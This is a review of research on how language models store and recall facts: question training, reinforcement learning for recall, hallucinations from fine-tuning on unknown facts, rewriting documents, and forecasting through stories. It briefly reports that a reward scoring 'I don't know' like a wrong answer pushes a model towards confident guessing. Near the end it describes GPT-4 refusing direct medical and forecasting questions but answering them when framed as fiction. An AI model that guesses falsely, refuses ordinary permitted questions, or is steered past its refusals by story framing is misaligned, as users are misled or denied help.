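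The exams had only 10, 93 and 306 questions, so the 30 per cent in the first column is three right answers. With 160 passages, training BART on them raised the score from four right answers to six. Training it to write out the passage before the answer raised the score to 19.

After question training, BART could hardly recite at all. The training might have damaged the stored facts, or it might have taught BART to give a short answer to everything. To separate the two tasks, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with one kind of tag around passages and another around questions. With 160 passages, BART could still restore 51.4 per cent of the hidden words after question training, so much of the apparent forgetting came from mixing up the tasks. The tags helped less with 547 passages, where BART restored only 16.2 per cent.

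Older closed-book tests had looked more encouraging. BART got 30 per cent of the popular WebQuestions set right, but 604 of its 609 correct answers also appeared as answers to the training questions. On SQuAD, which has much less overlap, the same model without the passages got 1.5 per cent right.

### Questions before documents

*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with Llama 2, a much larger model from Meta. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles on topics from 2023, most of them too recent for Llama 2 to have learned about, and had a language model write roughly five questions about each article. They tested Llama 2 on 256 articles about films and used another 1,720 film articles, with their questions, as training material.

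They measured how well the model had learned an article by its perplexity. For an article of T tokens, d₁ to d_T, this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(d_t | d₁, …, d_{t−1}))

which is the average next-token loss, turned back from a logarithm into an ordinary number. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that it predicts every token with certainty.

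After ten passes through the test articles, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on them fell to about 1, but it answered only 27.6 per cent of the questions about them correctly, up from 9.5 per cent before training. With the article in the prompt, it answered 72.2 per cent correctly, which is a fairer ceiling than 100 per cent because the scoring required an exact match. Instruction tuning on the questions about the other films, the usual next step, raised the score without the article in the prompt only to 30.3 per cent.

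Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to the way documents present facts. The article on *Oppenheimer* mentions in passing that "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", without repeating the film's title. To answer who edited *Oppenheimer*, the model must have connected Lame to the film. They reasoned that a model that has already learned how people ask about films might make that connection while it reads. Their method, pre-instruction-tuning, therefore trains the model first on the teaching questions and articles, and then on the plain text of the test articles.

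| Training | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Test articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then teaching questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Teaching questions, then test articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Teaching questions with their articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |

The smaller model's gain of 15 points reflects more than order, because pre-instruction-tuning went through the teaching questions three times and ordinary instruction tuning only once. To isolate the effect of order, Jiang and colleagues trained the model three times on each teaching question and its article in both conditions, and changed only which came first. The model later answered 38.2 per cent of the test questions when the teaching questions had come before their articles, and 27.2 per cent when they had come after. The lower score was no better than that of a model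 trained on no teaching material.

Other comparisons rule out simpler explanations. Training on the teaching articles without their questions gave 26.9 per cent, so training on more text about films did not help. Including the test articles in the question training, to keep the model from forgetting them, gave 30.2 per cent. Giving more weight in the loss to the words that answer questions also made little difference. An extra round of questions at the start raised the smaller model's score from 45.4 to 48.1 per cent, but an extra round just before the test articles did not help.

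The benefit carried over to other material. The smaller model answered 36.9 per cent of the film questions correctly after training with articles on other topics, compared with 23.6 per cent after ordinary instruction tuning on the same topics. On Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, the score rose from 29.6 to 58.1 per cent.

BART and Llama 2 are now old models, and their scores are a poor guide to what current models retain, but the difficulty they exposed has persisted. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* still cites the 62.7 per cent figure as a sign of how hard it is to teach a model new documents, and gets better results than repetition by varying the documents themselves. Recent work on question training has mostly turned to whether training on questions, without any documents, can bring out facts that a model learned long before.

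### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the usual name for the last stage of post-training, which developers have mostly used for mathematics and programming. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt used it for closed-book recall, training gpt-oss-20b on questions from TriviaQA. The reward for each attempt was

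reward = answer score + 0.1 × (format score − 1)

The answer score is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the response contains the right answer among other words, and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the model marks its final answer as instructed and 0 if not, so bad formatting lowers the reward by 0.1. The reward does not depend on the reasoning.

The model made eight attempts at each question. Training then compared each attempt with the average of the eight:

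advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of all eight

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and formats every attempt properly. If one attempt is correct, its advantage is 7/8. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would still train it to reproduce the correct answer.

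The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. For all sets except StrategyQA, an answer counts as correct if it contains the expected one. The middle column is for a model trained on its own successful reasoning, collected once at the start.

| Question set | Before training | Trained on its own successes | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
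| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

The model gained less on the four sets it had not trained on, and its gain on one of them, SimpleQA, was within the margin of error. Under exact-match scoring, the gain on TriviaQA was 27 points instead of 10. Most of those 27 points must come from the model learning to phrase its answers in the form that exact-match scoring requires.

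Ordinary fine-tuning on the TriviaQA answers reduced the model's accuracy to about 26 per cent, compared with the 45 per cent it had scored before training when made to answer without reasoning.

Ma and Hewitt tried this training because asking reasoning models to think step by step had slightly improved their recall, but only GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four models they tested, had also improved at mathematics. After reinforcement learning, gpt-oss-20b still gained 1.6 points on Natural Questions when asked to think step by step.

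The training did not clearly improve the reasoning. Its average length on TriviaQA rose only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in its content. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model named Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility and then answered "Abdul Hamid". The trained model immediately answered Rudyard Kipling. Perhaps it had simply become more likely to produce the right name.

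### Recall without written reasoning

Yang, Zang and colleagues (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2026) tested this by training Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer without reasoning first. The models received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers also removed every test question about a fact that appeared in training.

Accuracy rose by an average of about 10 percentage points across TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. On Natural Questions, the Llama model went from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 29.5 per cent, and taking the most common of 32 answers from the model before training helped only a little. A model with 72 billion parameters improved by a similar amount, from 34.6 to 49.6 per cent.

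Part of this improvement may come from the marking. A larger Qwen model marked the answers, both to set the reward in training and to score the test. Yang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human judges on 200 answers. It agreed with them on 89 per cent of the answers given before training and 95 per cent of those given after. It never accepted an answer the humans rejected, so every disagreement was a good answer marked wrong. The share of such answers therefore fell from 11 to 5 per cent. If the sample is typical, the models improved by about 6 points less than the scores suggest. The sample is too small to make this correction precise, but 6 points is a large part of an average gain of 10.

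The pattern of the gains still points to better access. Yang and colleagues took the questions a model had got wrong and counted how often it answered each one correctly in 128 attempts before training. Training fixed about 52 per cent of the failures on questions the model had answered correctly 9 to 16 times, but only 6 to 13 per cent on questions it had never answered correctly. A trained model did as well in one or two attempts as the original did in 16 or 32, but with 256 attempts each, the original did nearly as well. Training had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers that it had previously given only rarely.

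The hardest questions were the most useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each level of difficulty. Questions that the original model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts produced 83 per cent of the full gain, while those it usually got right produced 31 per cent. The models did answer some of the hard questions correctly as training went on, and the advantage formula gives a rare success a large weight because it scores far above the average of its group. But the method needs some correct answers to learn from, and training brought no real gain on SimpleQA, where the models began at 4 to 5 per cent.

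Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to distinguish facts a model has learned but fails to recall from facts it never learned. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question occur together in large text collections. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions it got wrong whose subject and answer never occurred together. They then tested it on questions whose subject and answer often occurred together, but which it had also failed to answer correctly in three attempts. The test questions covered different kinds of fact from the training questions, so the model could not have improved by learning, for example, the usual answers to questions about birthplaces.

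Accuracy on the test facts rose from 0 to 10.1 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It started at 0 because the test used only questions the model had failed, and the model would get a few of these right by luck on another try. The low score after ordinary fine-tuning suggests that luck explains little of the 10.1 per cent. The model still got about nine in ten of these common facts wrong.

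The two groups disagree about why this kind of training works. Zhang and colleagues got 9.6 per cent by repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own latest correct answers, almost as much as with full reinforcement learning. When they collected the correct answers only once, they got 2.4 per cent. They conclude that fresh attempts matter and that penalising wrong answers adds little. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on fresh correct answers, but on Natural Questions their Llama model reached only 36.7 per cent that way, 10 points less than with reinforcement learning. They therefore consider penalising wrong answers essential. The results may differ partly because the groups refreshed the answers at different rates. Both groups agree that the model should learn from answers it produced itself.

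### When the questions contain new facts

Ordinary question training carries a risk when it is used to add knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first sorted questions by how well PaLM 2, a Google model, could already answer them. They put each question to the model 170 times, using ten different prompts, and called the fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

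The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it began to give wrong answers about other things. A simple formula fitted the test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. A model that has learned a set of only known facts would score about 44 per cent, and one that has learned a set of only unknown facts would score about 29 per cent. The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8 per cent of the questions for which its most probable answer had originally been correct every time.

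Unknown facts take longer to learn, so stopping training early avoids most of the harm. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found a similar difference in speed for facts about medical terms. At any point in training, the model was 2.6 times as likely to learn a fact next if it already showed some latent knowledge of it.

Removing the unknown facts from the training set also works. A third remedy is to keep the questions about unknown facts but replace their answers with "I don't know". When half the training facts were unknown, a model trained this way answered only 58.7 per cent of questions and was right on 61.8 per cent of those. Over all questions, it was right on about 36 per cent and wrong on 22 per cent. A model trained on the real answers and stopped early was right on 43 per cent and wrong on 57 per cent, so replacing the answers prevented many false answers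 but also some correct ones.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that learning unknown facts teaches a model to answer without a basis in what it knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in newer Qwen and Llama models, whose accuracy on facts they had known fell by about 15 points, but they propose a different cause. They taught two models which countries invented places were in. One model learned places with realistic names such as "Bergadena", and the other learned places with random names such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million such facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the random ones. Partly random names led to drops between the two.

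If the harm came only from training the model to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should have done equal harm. Kaplan and colleagues argue instead that the model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so training it to link Bergadena to Greece also shifts its representation of Milan towards Greece. The test does not quite rule out the earlier explanation, because a model might learn to make up answers only for names that resemble those it trained on. Realistic invented names would then also do more harm to its answers about real places.

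The harm can be avoided in either case. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model whenever its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself, which cut the drop from 15 points to about 2 while the model still learned the new facts. Training only the attention layers protected the old facts slightly better, but the model then learned hardly any new ones. They also note that some of the lost facts may still be in the weights, where the model just has trouble retrieving them. Testing whether the model can still continue the original passages after fine-tuning would help to settle this.

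Reinforcement learning largely avoids this hazard, because a fact that the model never produces earns no reward and so doesn't change the weights. But a reward like Ma and Hewitt's gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so it favours guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe. If the model started giving false answers to questions it used to decline, Ma and Hewitt's accuracy figures would not show the change.

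### What question training repairs

Training on questions fixes some failures that have little to do with memory. BART needed tags to distinguish reciting from answering, and gpt-oss-20b had to learn to phrase its answers as the scoring required. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, training on questions that the models usually got right already could provide nearly a third of the gain. A model could hardly learn to recall previously inaccessible facts from those questions, but it could learn what kind of answer to give. Developers have already trained current assistants on enormous numbers of questions, so few failures of this kind should remain.

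Reinforcement learning also helps a model recall facts that it rarely gives. To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues compared the internal states of a base Qwen model with those of its published descendants. Post-training had changed the states for questions about medical codes more than those for plain statements of the same facts, which would be expected if it changed how the model retrieves facts more than how it stores them. However, the difference was small in the instruction-tuned version, whose average similarity to the base model was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. The published versions also differ in ways other than reinforcement learning.

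"Searching better" may overstate what Yang and colleagues observed. Their models wrote no reasoning, and the advantage of training nearly vanished when the original model could make 256 attempts. By contrast, the benefit of thinking often grew with the number of attempts in the experiments with Gemini and Qwen3. Training for direct answers seems mainly to make a model more likely to give correct answers that it already gives occasionally, while thinking can also lead it to answers it would almost never give otherwise. Ma and Hewitt's training could in principle do both, although the Kipling example looks more like the first effect.

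A model stores a fact differently only if the questions come before the document or alongside it. This is the best explanation for why pre-instruction-tuning works, since the same questions were useless when they came after their articles. Jiang and colleagues did not check this inside the model, but work on mixed training with invented biographies found that the internal states for a biography and for a question about it became more alike.

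A developer whose model has already learned its documents can no longer choose that order. Reinforcement learning can then recover facts that the model sometimes gives. So far it has done little for the facts tested by SimpleQA, which the models almost never give. For those, the developer may have to go back to the documents.

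## Rewriting the documents a model learns from

Repeatedly training a model on the same documents does little to help it answer questions about the facts in them. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 obscure SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The model answered 7 per cent correctly at first, 16 per cent after repeated training on the relevant articles, and 66 per cent after training on rewritten versions of them.

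Rewriting the documents applies knowledge augmentation to a model that has finished pretraining. A language model writes new versions of the documents, and the target model, which may be the same model, trains on those versions.

### One news item in several forms

Take a short invented news item:

> Ines Tolland, a former harbour pilot, has won the mayoral election in Marrow Bay. She beat the incumbent, Piet Oduya, by 212 votes and has promised to close the Kestrel Street incinerator.

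The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the item in a language model's prompt, with an instruction to rewrite it in a particular way.
2. Repeat this with other instructions until there are dozens or hundreds of versions.
3. Train the target model to predict the next token of these versions, usually mixed with some ordinary text to limit forgetting. Further training of this kind on new documents is called continued pretraining.
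4. Ask the model about the election without showing it the item or any of the rewrites.

| Kind of rewrite | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Voters in Marrow Bay have replaced Piet Oduya with Ines Tolland, who once piloted ships in the harbour and won by 212 votes. |
| Question and answer | Who promised to close the Kestrel Street incinerator? Ines Tolland, the winner of the mayoral election in Marrow Bay. |
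| Summary | Marrow Bay's next mayor is a challenger who wants to close an incinerator. |
| Implication | Piet Oduya will have to leave office. |
| Relation between entities | Oduya's defeat puts the Kestrel Street incinerator in doubt, because Ines Tolland, who beat him, has promised to close it. |

The original sentence about the incinerator doesn't name Tolland, but the question-and-answer version puts the two side by side, in the opposite order. The last two rewrites also state things that the article leaves the reader to infer.

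### Writing about how things relate

Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes EntiGraph, a method for producing the last kind of rewrite in large numbers. The method first appeared in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024). One prompt has a model list the people, places, objects and ideas in a document. Each further prompt has a model explain how two or three of these relate in that document. A text with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so the generator can still find new topics after it would have run out of new paraphrases.

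Yang tested this on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension set based on 265 articles and short books. GPT-4-Turbo generated 455 million tokens from their 1.3 million, and Llama 3 8B trained on the result. The test had 4,609 four-option questions. Each named the title and author, and the models could reason briefly before answering.

| Model and setting | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, closed-book | 39.5% |
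| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training, closed-book | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieved passages | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training, with retrieved passages | 62.6% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 with the whole document | 86.1% |

In the rows with retrieved passages, a search system found relevant parts of the texts and put them in the prompt. Training on the original texts alone made Llama worse. Training on paraphrases helped, but scores rose much more slowly than with EntiGraph, where each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points.

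Yang notes that EntiGraph training gives a closed-book model 80 per cent of the gain from retrieval. The gap is this small partly because Llama, with 8 billion parameters, makes poor use of the passages it receives. Retrieval found the right article for more than 99 per cent of the questions, yet Llama still missed about 40 per cent of them. GPT-4, by comparison, gained 35 points from having the document.

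GPT-4-Turbo might also have added its own knowledge to the text. To check, Yang generated the text with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead, a model about as capable as the one being trained. Accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate, and with 334 million tokens it still exceeded GPT-4's closed-book score.

Yang explains the shape of the curve with a simple mathematical model. It assumes that the target model memorises every pair of entities whose relation the text states and infers nothing else. Each rewrite picks a random pair and, if a chain of stated relations connects the two, writes out the chain. After t rewrites, the share of pairs that the target model knows is approximately

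accuracy(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σₖ μₖ × (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of pairs that the source relates directly, and C is roughly the share that chains can connect. In the news item, for example, Oduya and the incinerator are connected only through Tolland. The connected pairs fall into groups. Group k contains a fraction μₖ of these pairs, and aₖ is the chance that one rewrite covers a given pair in the group. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then with the logarithm of the number of rewrites, and finally levels off. The formula fits the QuALITY results closely, though a sum of exponentials is flexible enough to fit many smooth curves. In this account, the target model only has to memorise the results of the generator's reasoning.

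### Letting the model decide how to study

EntiGraph uses the same kind of prompt for every document, whereas in Active Reading, Lin and colleagues have a model suggest ways to study each document and then apply each suggestion. For the election, it might suggest a timeline, a quiz or a comparison of the candidates. One version of the prompt gives no purpose, while the other mentions the coming test, such as a trivia competition, and has the model think of likely questions first.

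Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words with each method and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. The second column of results covers FinanceBench questions that ask for information stated in companies' financial filings.

| Training or setting | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
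| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, no stated purpose | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, with the test described | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| No training, document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, document in the prompt | 90.6% | 92.5% |

On the Wikipedia questions, Active Reading matched the model without that training, given the article in its prompt instead. But that was a base model, and the last row shows how much better a larger assistant did with the same articles. On the full FinanceBench set, which includes questions that require calculation and reasoning, Active Reading reached at most 27 per cent, compared with 44 per cent with the document in the prompt.

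Those results came from training on only the articles behind the questions, about 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many other articles, accuracy fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, and by mixing in far more ordinary text. The amount of training on the relevant articles had not changed, and the researchers do not know why the ordinary text helped.

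They then applied the method to all 6 million articles, which produced a trillion tokens. The resulting model, WikiExpert, has 8 billion parameters and answered 23.5 per cent of SimpleQA questions. The original Llama answered 7.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, answered 24.9 per cent. On Natural Questions, which asks about better-known facts, the score rose only from 29.0 to 31.2 per cent.

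### Questions and documents together

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used QuALITY again, with up to 700 million synthetic tokens. When models trained on questions alone or rewritten documents alone, their accuracy levelled off below that of retrieval. With an equal mixture of the two, accuracy kept improving and passed that of retrieval. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mixture reached 67.0 per cent and retrieval 65.3. The mixture's accuracy rose to 68.2 per cent when the generator wrote each document around a particular question.

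Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B and on two other sets, one of them LongHealth, which asks about long clinical documents.

| Questions | Model | Trained, closed-book | Untrained, with retrieval | Trained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
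| LongHealth | Qwen | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

Closed-book training beat retrieval in five of the six cases, though mostly by a few points, and using both was always best. Han and colleagues had the generator briefly explain each synthetic answer, and training on answers without explanations worked poorly. They suspect that Lin and colleagues got worse results from questions than from Active Reading because their answers were short.

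### Drawing inferences in advance

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared what Gemini 1.5 Flash could infer from the same new facts when it was fine-tuned on them and when they were all in its prompt.

The difference between putting facts in the prompt and fine-tuning on them was largest for reversal. The test used the invented celebrities from "The Reversal Curse", gave the model a description, and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names. The model was almost always right with the facts in the prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Its fine-tuned accuracy was well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because it preferred names that had followed a description in training.

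Another test used syllogisms about invented words, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. Models fine-tuned on the premises scored somewhat above chance, and models given the premises in the prompt scored much higher. Fine-tuned models also beat chance on reversals in a larger invented world of animals and objects, perhaps because they could infer the answer from related facts.

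Lampinen and colleagues tried to repair the failures by having a language model draw the inferences before training. One prompt asked it to rephrase and reverse each statement. Another supplied the whole set of documents and asked what followed from combining them. Fine-tuning on the original facts and these inferences largely closed the gap with putting the facts in the prompt, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better. The hardest questions concerned categories for which the training text gave only the parent category. If the text identifies an animal only as a mammal, for example, the model has to infer everything else about it, and neither method made this easy.

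In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) ran a similar comparison with 75 hypothetical news items and 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4. The answer, 28, is not in the news item, so a model cannot answer correctly by repeating what it read.

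Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more usually answered questions about a piece of news well when it was in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on it. Park and colleagues tried fine-tuning on paraphrases of the news, on its implications, and on questions and answers that the model wrote itself, with the news in view when it answered. Paraphrases hardly helped. The questions and answers worked best, and in mathematics and coding the larger models trained on them did nearly as well as with the news in the prompt. A considerable gap between the two remained for discoveries, records and world events.

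The benefit almost disappeared when each training example began with the news item and continued with the question and answer. The loss on the answer is −log P(28 | news, question), which is already low when the news comes first, so training changes the weights very little. The fixed biographies of invented people caused the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues likewise got better results when they split their rewritten documents into single sentences. Textbooks, which define a term and then use it for pages, may therefore be harder to learn from than one would expect from their length.

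### Errors, forgetting and familiar questions

A rewriting model can add mistakes. Yang and colleagues checked 150 sentences from the EntiGraph text and judged about half to be matters of interpretation. The source supported 94 per cent of the rest, which leaves about four unsupported sentences. Scattered errors probably do limited harm, since the correct version will appear more often. But if the rewriting model misread a passage the same way every time, the model trained on its text would learn the mistake. Yang expects more errors with difficult material such as research papers.

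Models are also poor at checking new claims against their own knowledge. In *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026), Qwen3-14B wrote questions about short scientific passages and tested whether the answers fitted what it already knew. Fourteen of the 20 passages about real discoveries passed every check, as did 13 of the 19 plausible fabrications. Checking a rewrite against its source should be easier, because the model can read both, but it would not catch errors in the source.

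Training on rewrites can weaken other abilities. WikiExpert's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 54.4 to 48.6 per cent, and its score on a programming test fell from 48.0 to 39.4, even though half of its training text was ordinary pretraining data. Most of its other general scores changed little. Park and colleagues found that fine-tuned models sometimes got worse at using a news item in the prompt, although longer training often reversed this.

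The rewrites may also resemble the test questions. Lin and colleagues checked 100 Wikipedia questions and found that synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more of them than Active Reading did, yet taught the model less. Telling the generator about the test also made little difference. Both results count against the idea that the models simply memorised the test questions in advance. But Han and colleagues report that accuracy fell when the synthetic text left out details such as a story's title and author. Yang's test questions include these details, but a user who half remembers a story might not supply them.

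### The cost of each fact

Park and colleagues generated 1,024 training conversations for each news item, though many of the items are only one sentence long. Active Reading's 4 billion words come to about 1.2 million for each Wikipedia question in the test, although the articles also contain many facts the test didn't cover. *SPA* (2026) found that five rewrites per passage were too few for 200 SQuAD passages and used as many as 3,200.

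Larger models need less synthetic text to match retrieval. Han and colleagues estimate that on QuALITY, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters needs 102 synthetic tokens per original token, while one with 1.7 billion needs 813. Both estimates extrapolate from a trend measured up to about 50 synthetic tokens per original token, so the figure of 813 is especially uncertain.

They approximate the computation as

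operations ≈ 2 × M × D + 6 × N × D

where D is the number of synthetic tokens, M the number of parameters in the generator and N the number in the model being trained. For 700 million tokens, a 70-billion-parameter generator and an 8-billion-parameter target, this gives 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Real runs would take considerably longer, because the estimate assumes peak speed and counts one pass through the text, while Han and colleagues made two.

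Retrieval takes more computation per question. If it adds 4,000 tokens to the prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 8 billion × 4,000 = 6.4 × 10¹³ extra operations, not counting the search. By this rough calculation, the training takes as much computation as retrieval for two million questions. Few collections of 265 texts get that many questions. With retrieval, a new document also only needs to be added to the search index, whereas a trained model needs new rewrites and more training.

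Lin and colleagues argue that knowledge in the weights still has advantages, including faster answers and the chance to connect facts that a search would not bring together. Han and colleagues' results also support using training in addition to retrieval, at least where accuracy matters more than cost.

### Opening access or teaching again

A rewrite might help a model recall a fact it has already stored, or it might teach the fact again in a more convenient form. The difference affects how much rewriting a developer has to pay for. If rewriting some documents improved the model's recall of facts from others, a developer could rewrite a sample and improve recall across all of them. If each rewrite teaches only its own contents, the developer has to pay for rewrites covering every fact and know in advance which documents will matter.

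Park and colleagues made up most of the facts in *New News*, so the models can have learned those only from the training. The models in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments also seem to have learned the reversals as new facts, since the added sentences state the reverse direction outright. That fits the signs of separate storage that Coda-Forno and colleagues found.

The results on the Wikipedia questions are less clear. Llama had almost certainly trained on those articles before, so it may have stored many of the answers without being able to give them. Lin and colleagues did not test whether it could complete the original passages. Even if it could, a model that trains on "Who promised to close the incinerator? Ines Tolland" can learn the answer from that line alone, whether or not it remembered the article.

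One result from Han and colleagues does point to better access to stored facts. They trained a model on rewritten QuALITY stories mixed with questions about LongHealth's clinical documents. It answered questions about the stories better than a model trained on the rewritten stories alone, even though the medical questions contained nothing about them. The model must have learned something general from the medical questions about how to use stored facts, or at least how to answer questions about them. Training with questions about the stories themselves worked better still, so part of the benefit of those questions came from teaching the facts again.

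A more direct test would use facts that a model can supply when continuing the original passage but not when answering a question. Researchers could rewrite the documents containing half of these facts, train the model on the rewrites, and then ask it about the other half. If its answers improved, the cause would have to be better access to facts it had already learned, because the training would not have repeated them.

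## Forecasting by question, by story and by the probability of a text

A model asked about the future has no stored answer to recall and no passage to continue. Before an election, for example, no document in its training data gives the winner. The elicitation gap can therefore affect the forecast only through the facts and general patterns that the model draws on. A test like WikiProfile can show whether the model recalls the facts, but it cannot detect the patterns, because they are spread over thousands of documents and not stated in any single passage.

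One wrong forecast is weak evidence of anything, since an event with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

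The obvious way to get a forecast is to ask the model for one. A user can also have the model write a story set after the event, in which a character reports what happened, or compare the probabilities the model gives to statements describing different outcomes. Stories and statements look more like a model's training documents than questions do, so if the elicitation gap hurts forecasts, these two methods might work better than asking.

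### Stories about the Oscars and the economy

*ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) tested forecasting by story on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April and June 2023. OpenAI said both models' training data ended in September 2021, so it should not have covered the events of 2022.

For the 2022 Academy Awards, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt had the model write a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two assistants ran each prompt 50 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the actual winner.

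| Award and winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture, *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Smith and DeBose also usually won in GPT-3.5's stories, but J. K. Simmons won the award that actually went to Kotsur in 83 per cent of them, and *CODA* never won.

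A hundred stories about one award show how consistently the model picks a name, but they are only one forecast. The experiment covers five outcomes, and the name GPT-4 picked most often won in four of them. The percentages also don't work as probabilities, since few careful forecasters would have been 100 per cent sure of Kotsur six months before the ceremony.

Direct questions about the economy produced no forecasts. In one story, an unnamed economist lectured students on the past year's inflation and unemployment, month by month. In another, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, gave the figures in a speech. GPT-4's forecasts were mostly wrong in the economist's lecture, but its unemployment forecasts in Powell's speech were good. The typical figure followed the actual decline, and the spread of answers included the true rate every month.

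Powell's inflation figures were closer to what consumers had expected in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. They also varied widely. For October 2021, only a month after the training data ended, the middle 90 per cent of them ran from 2.5 to 6.25 per cent, a range that can easily include the right number.

When Pham and Cunningham added Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting oil embargo to the prompt, Powell's figures became less accurate, and his inflation figures fell. If the story had given GPT-4 better access to what it had learned about economics, news of an oil embargo should have made the figures more accurate.

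### Refusals and later data

Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had made its models less likely to make predictions. In their medical example, GPT-4 declined to say what might cause a headache and blood in the urine when asked directly, and recommended seeing a doctor. When asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play in which a patient has these symptoms, it had the doctor mention an infection, kidney stones and cancer.

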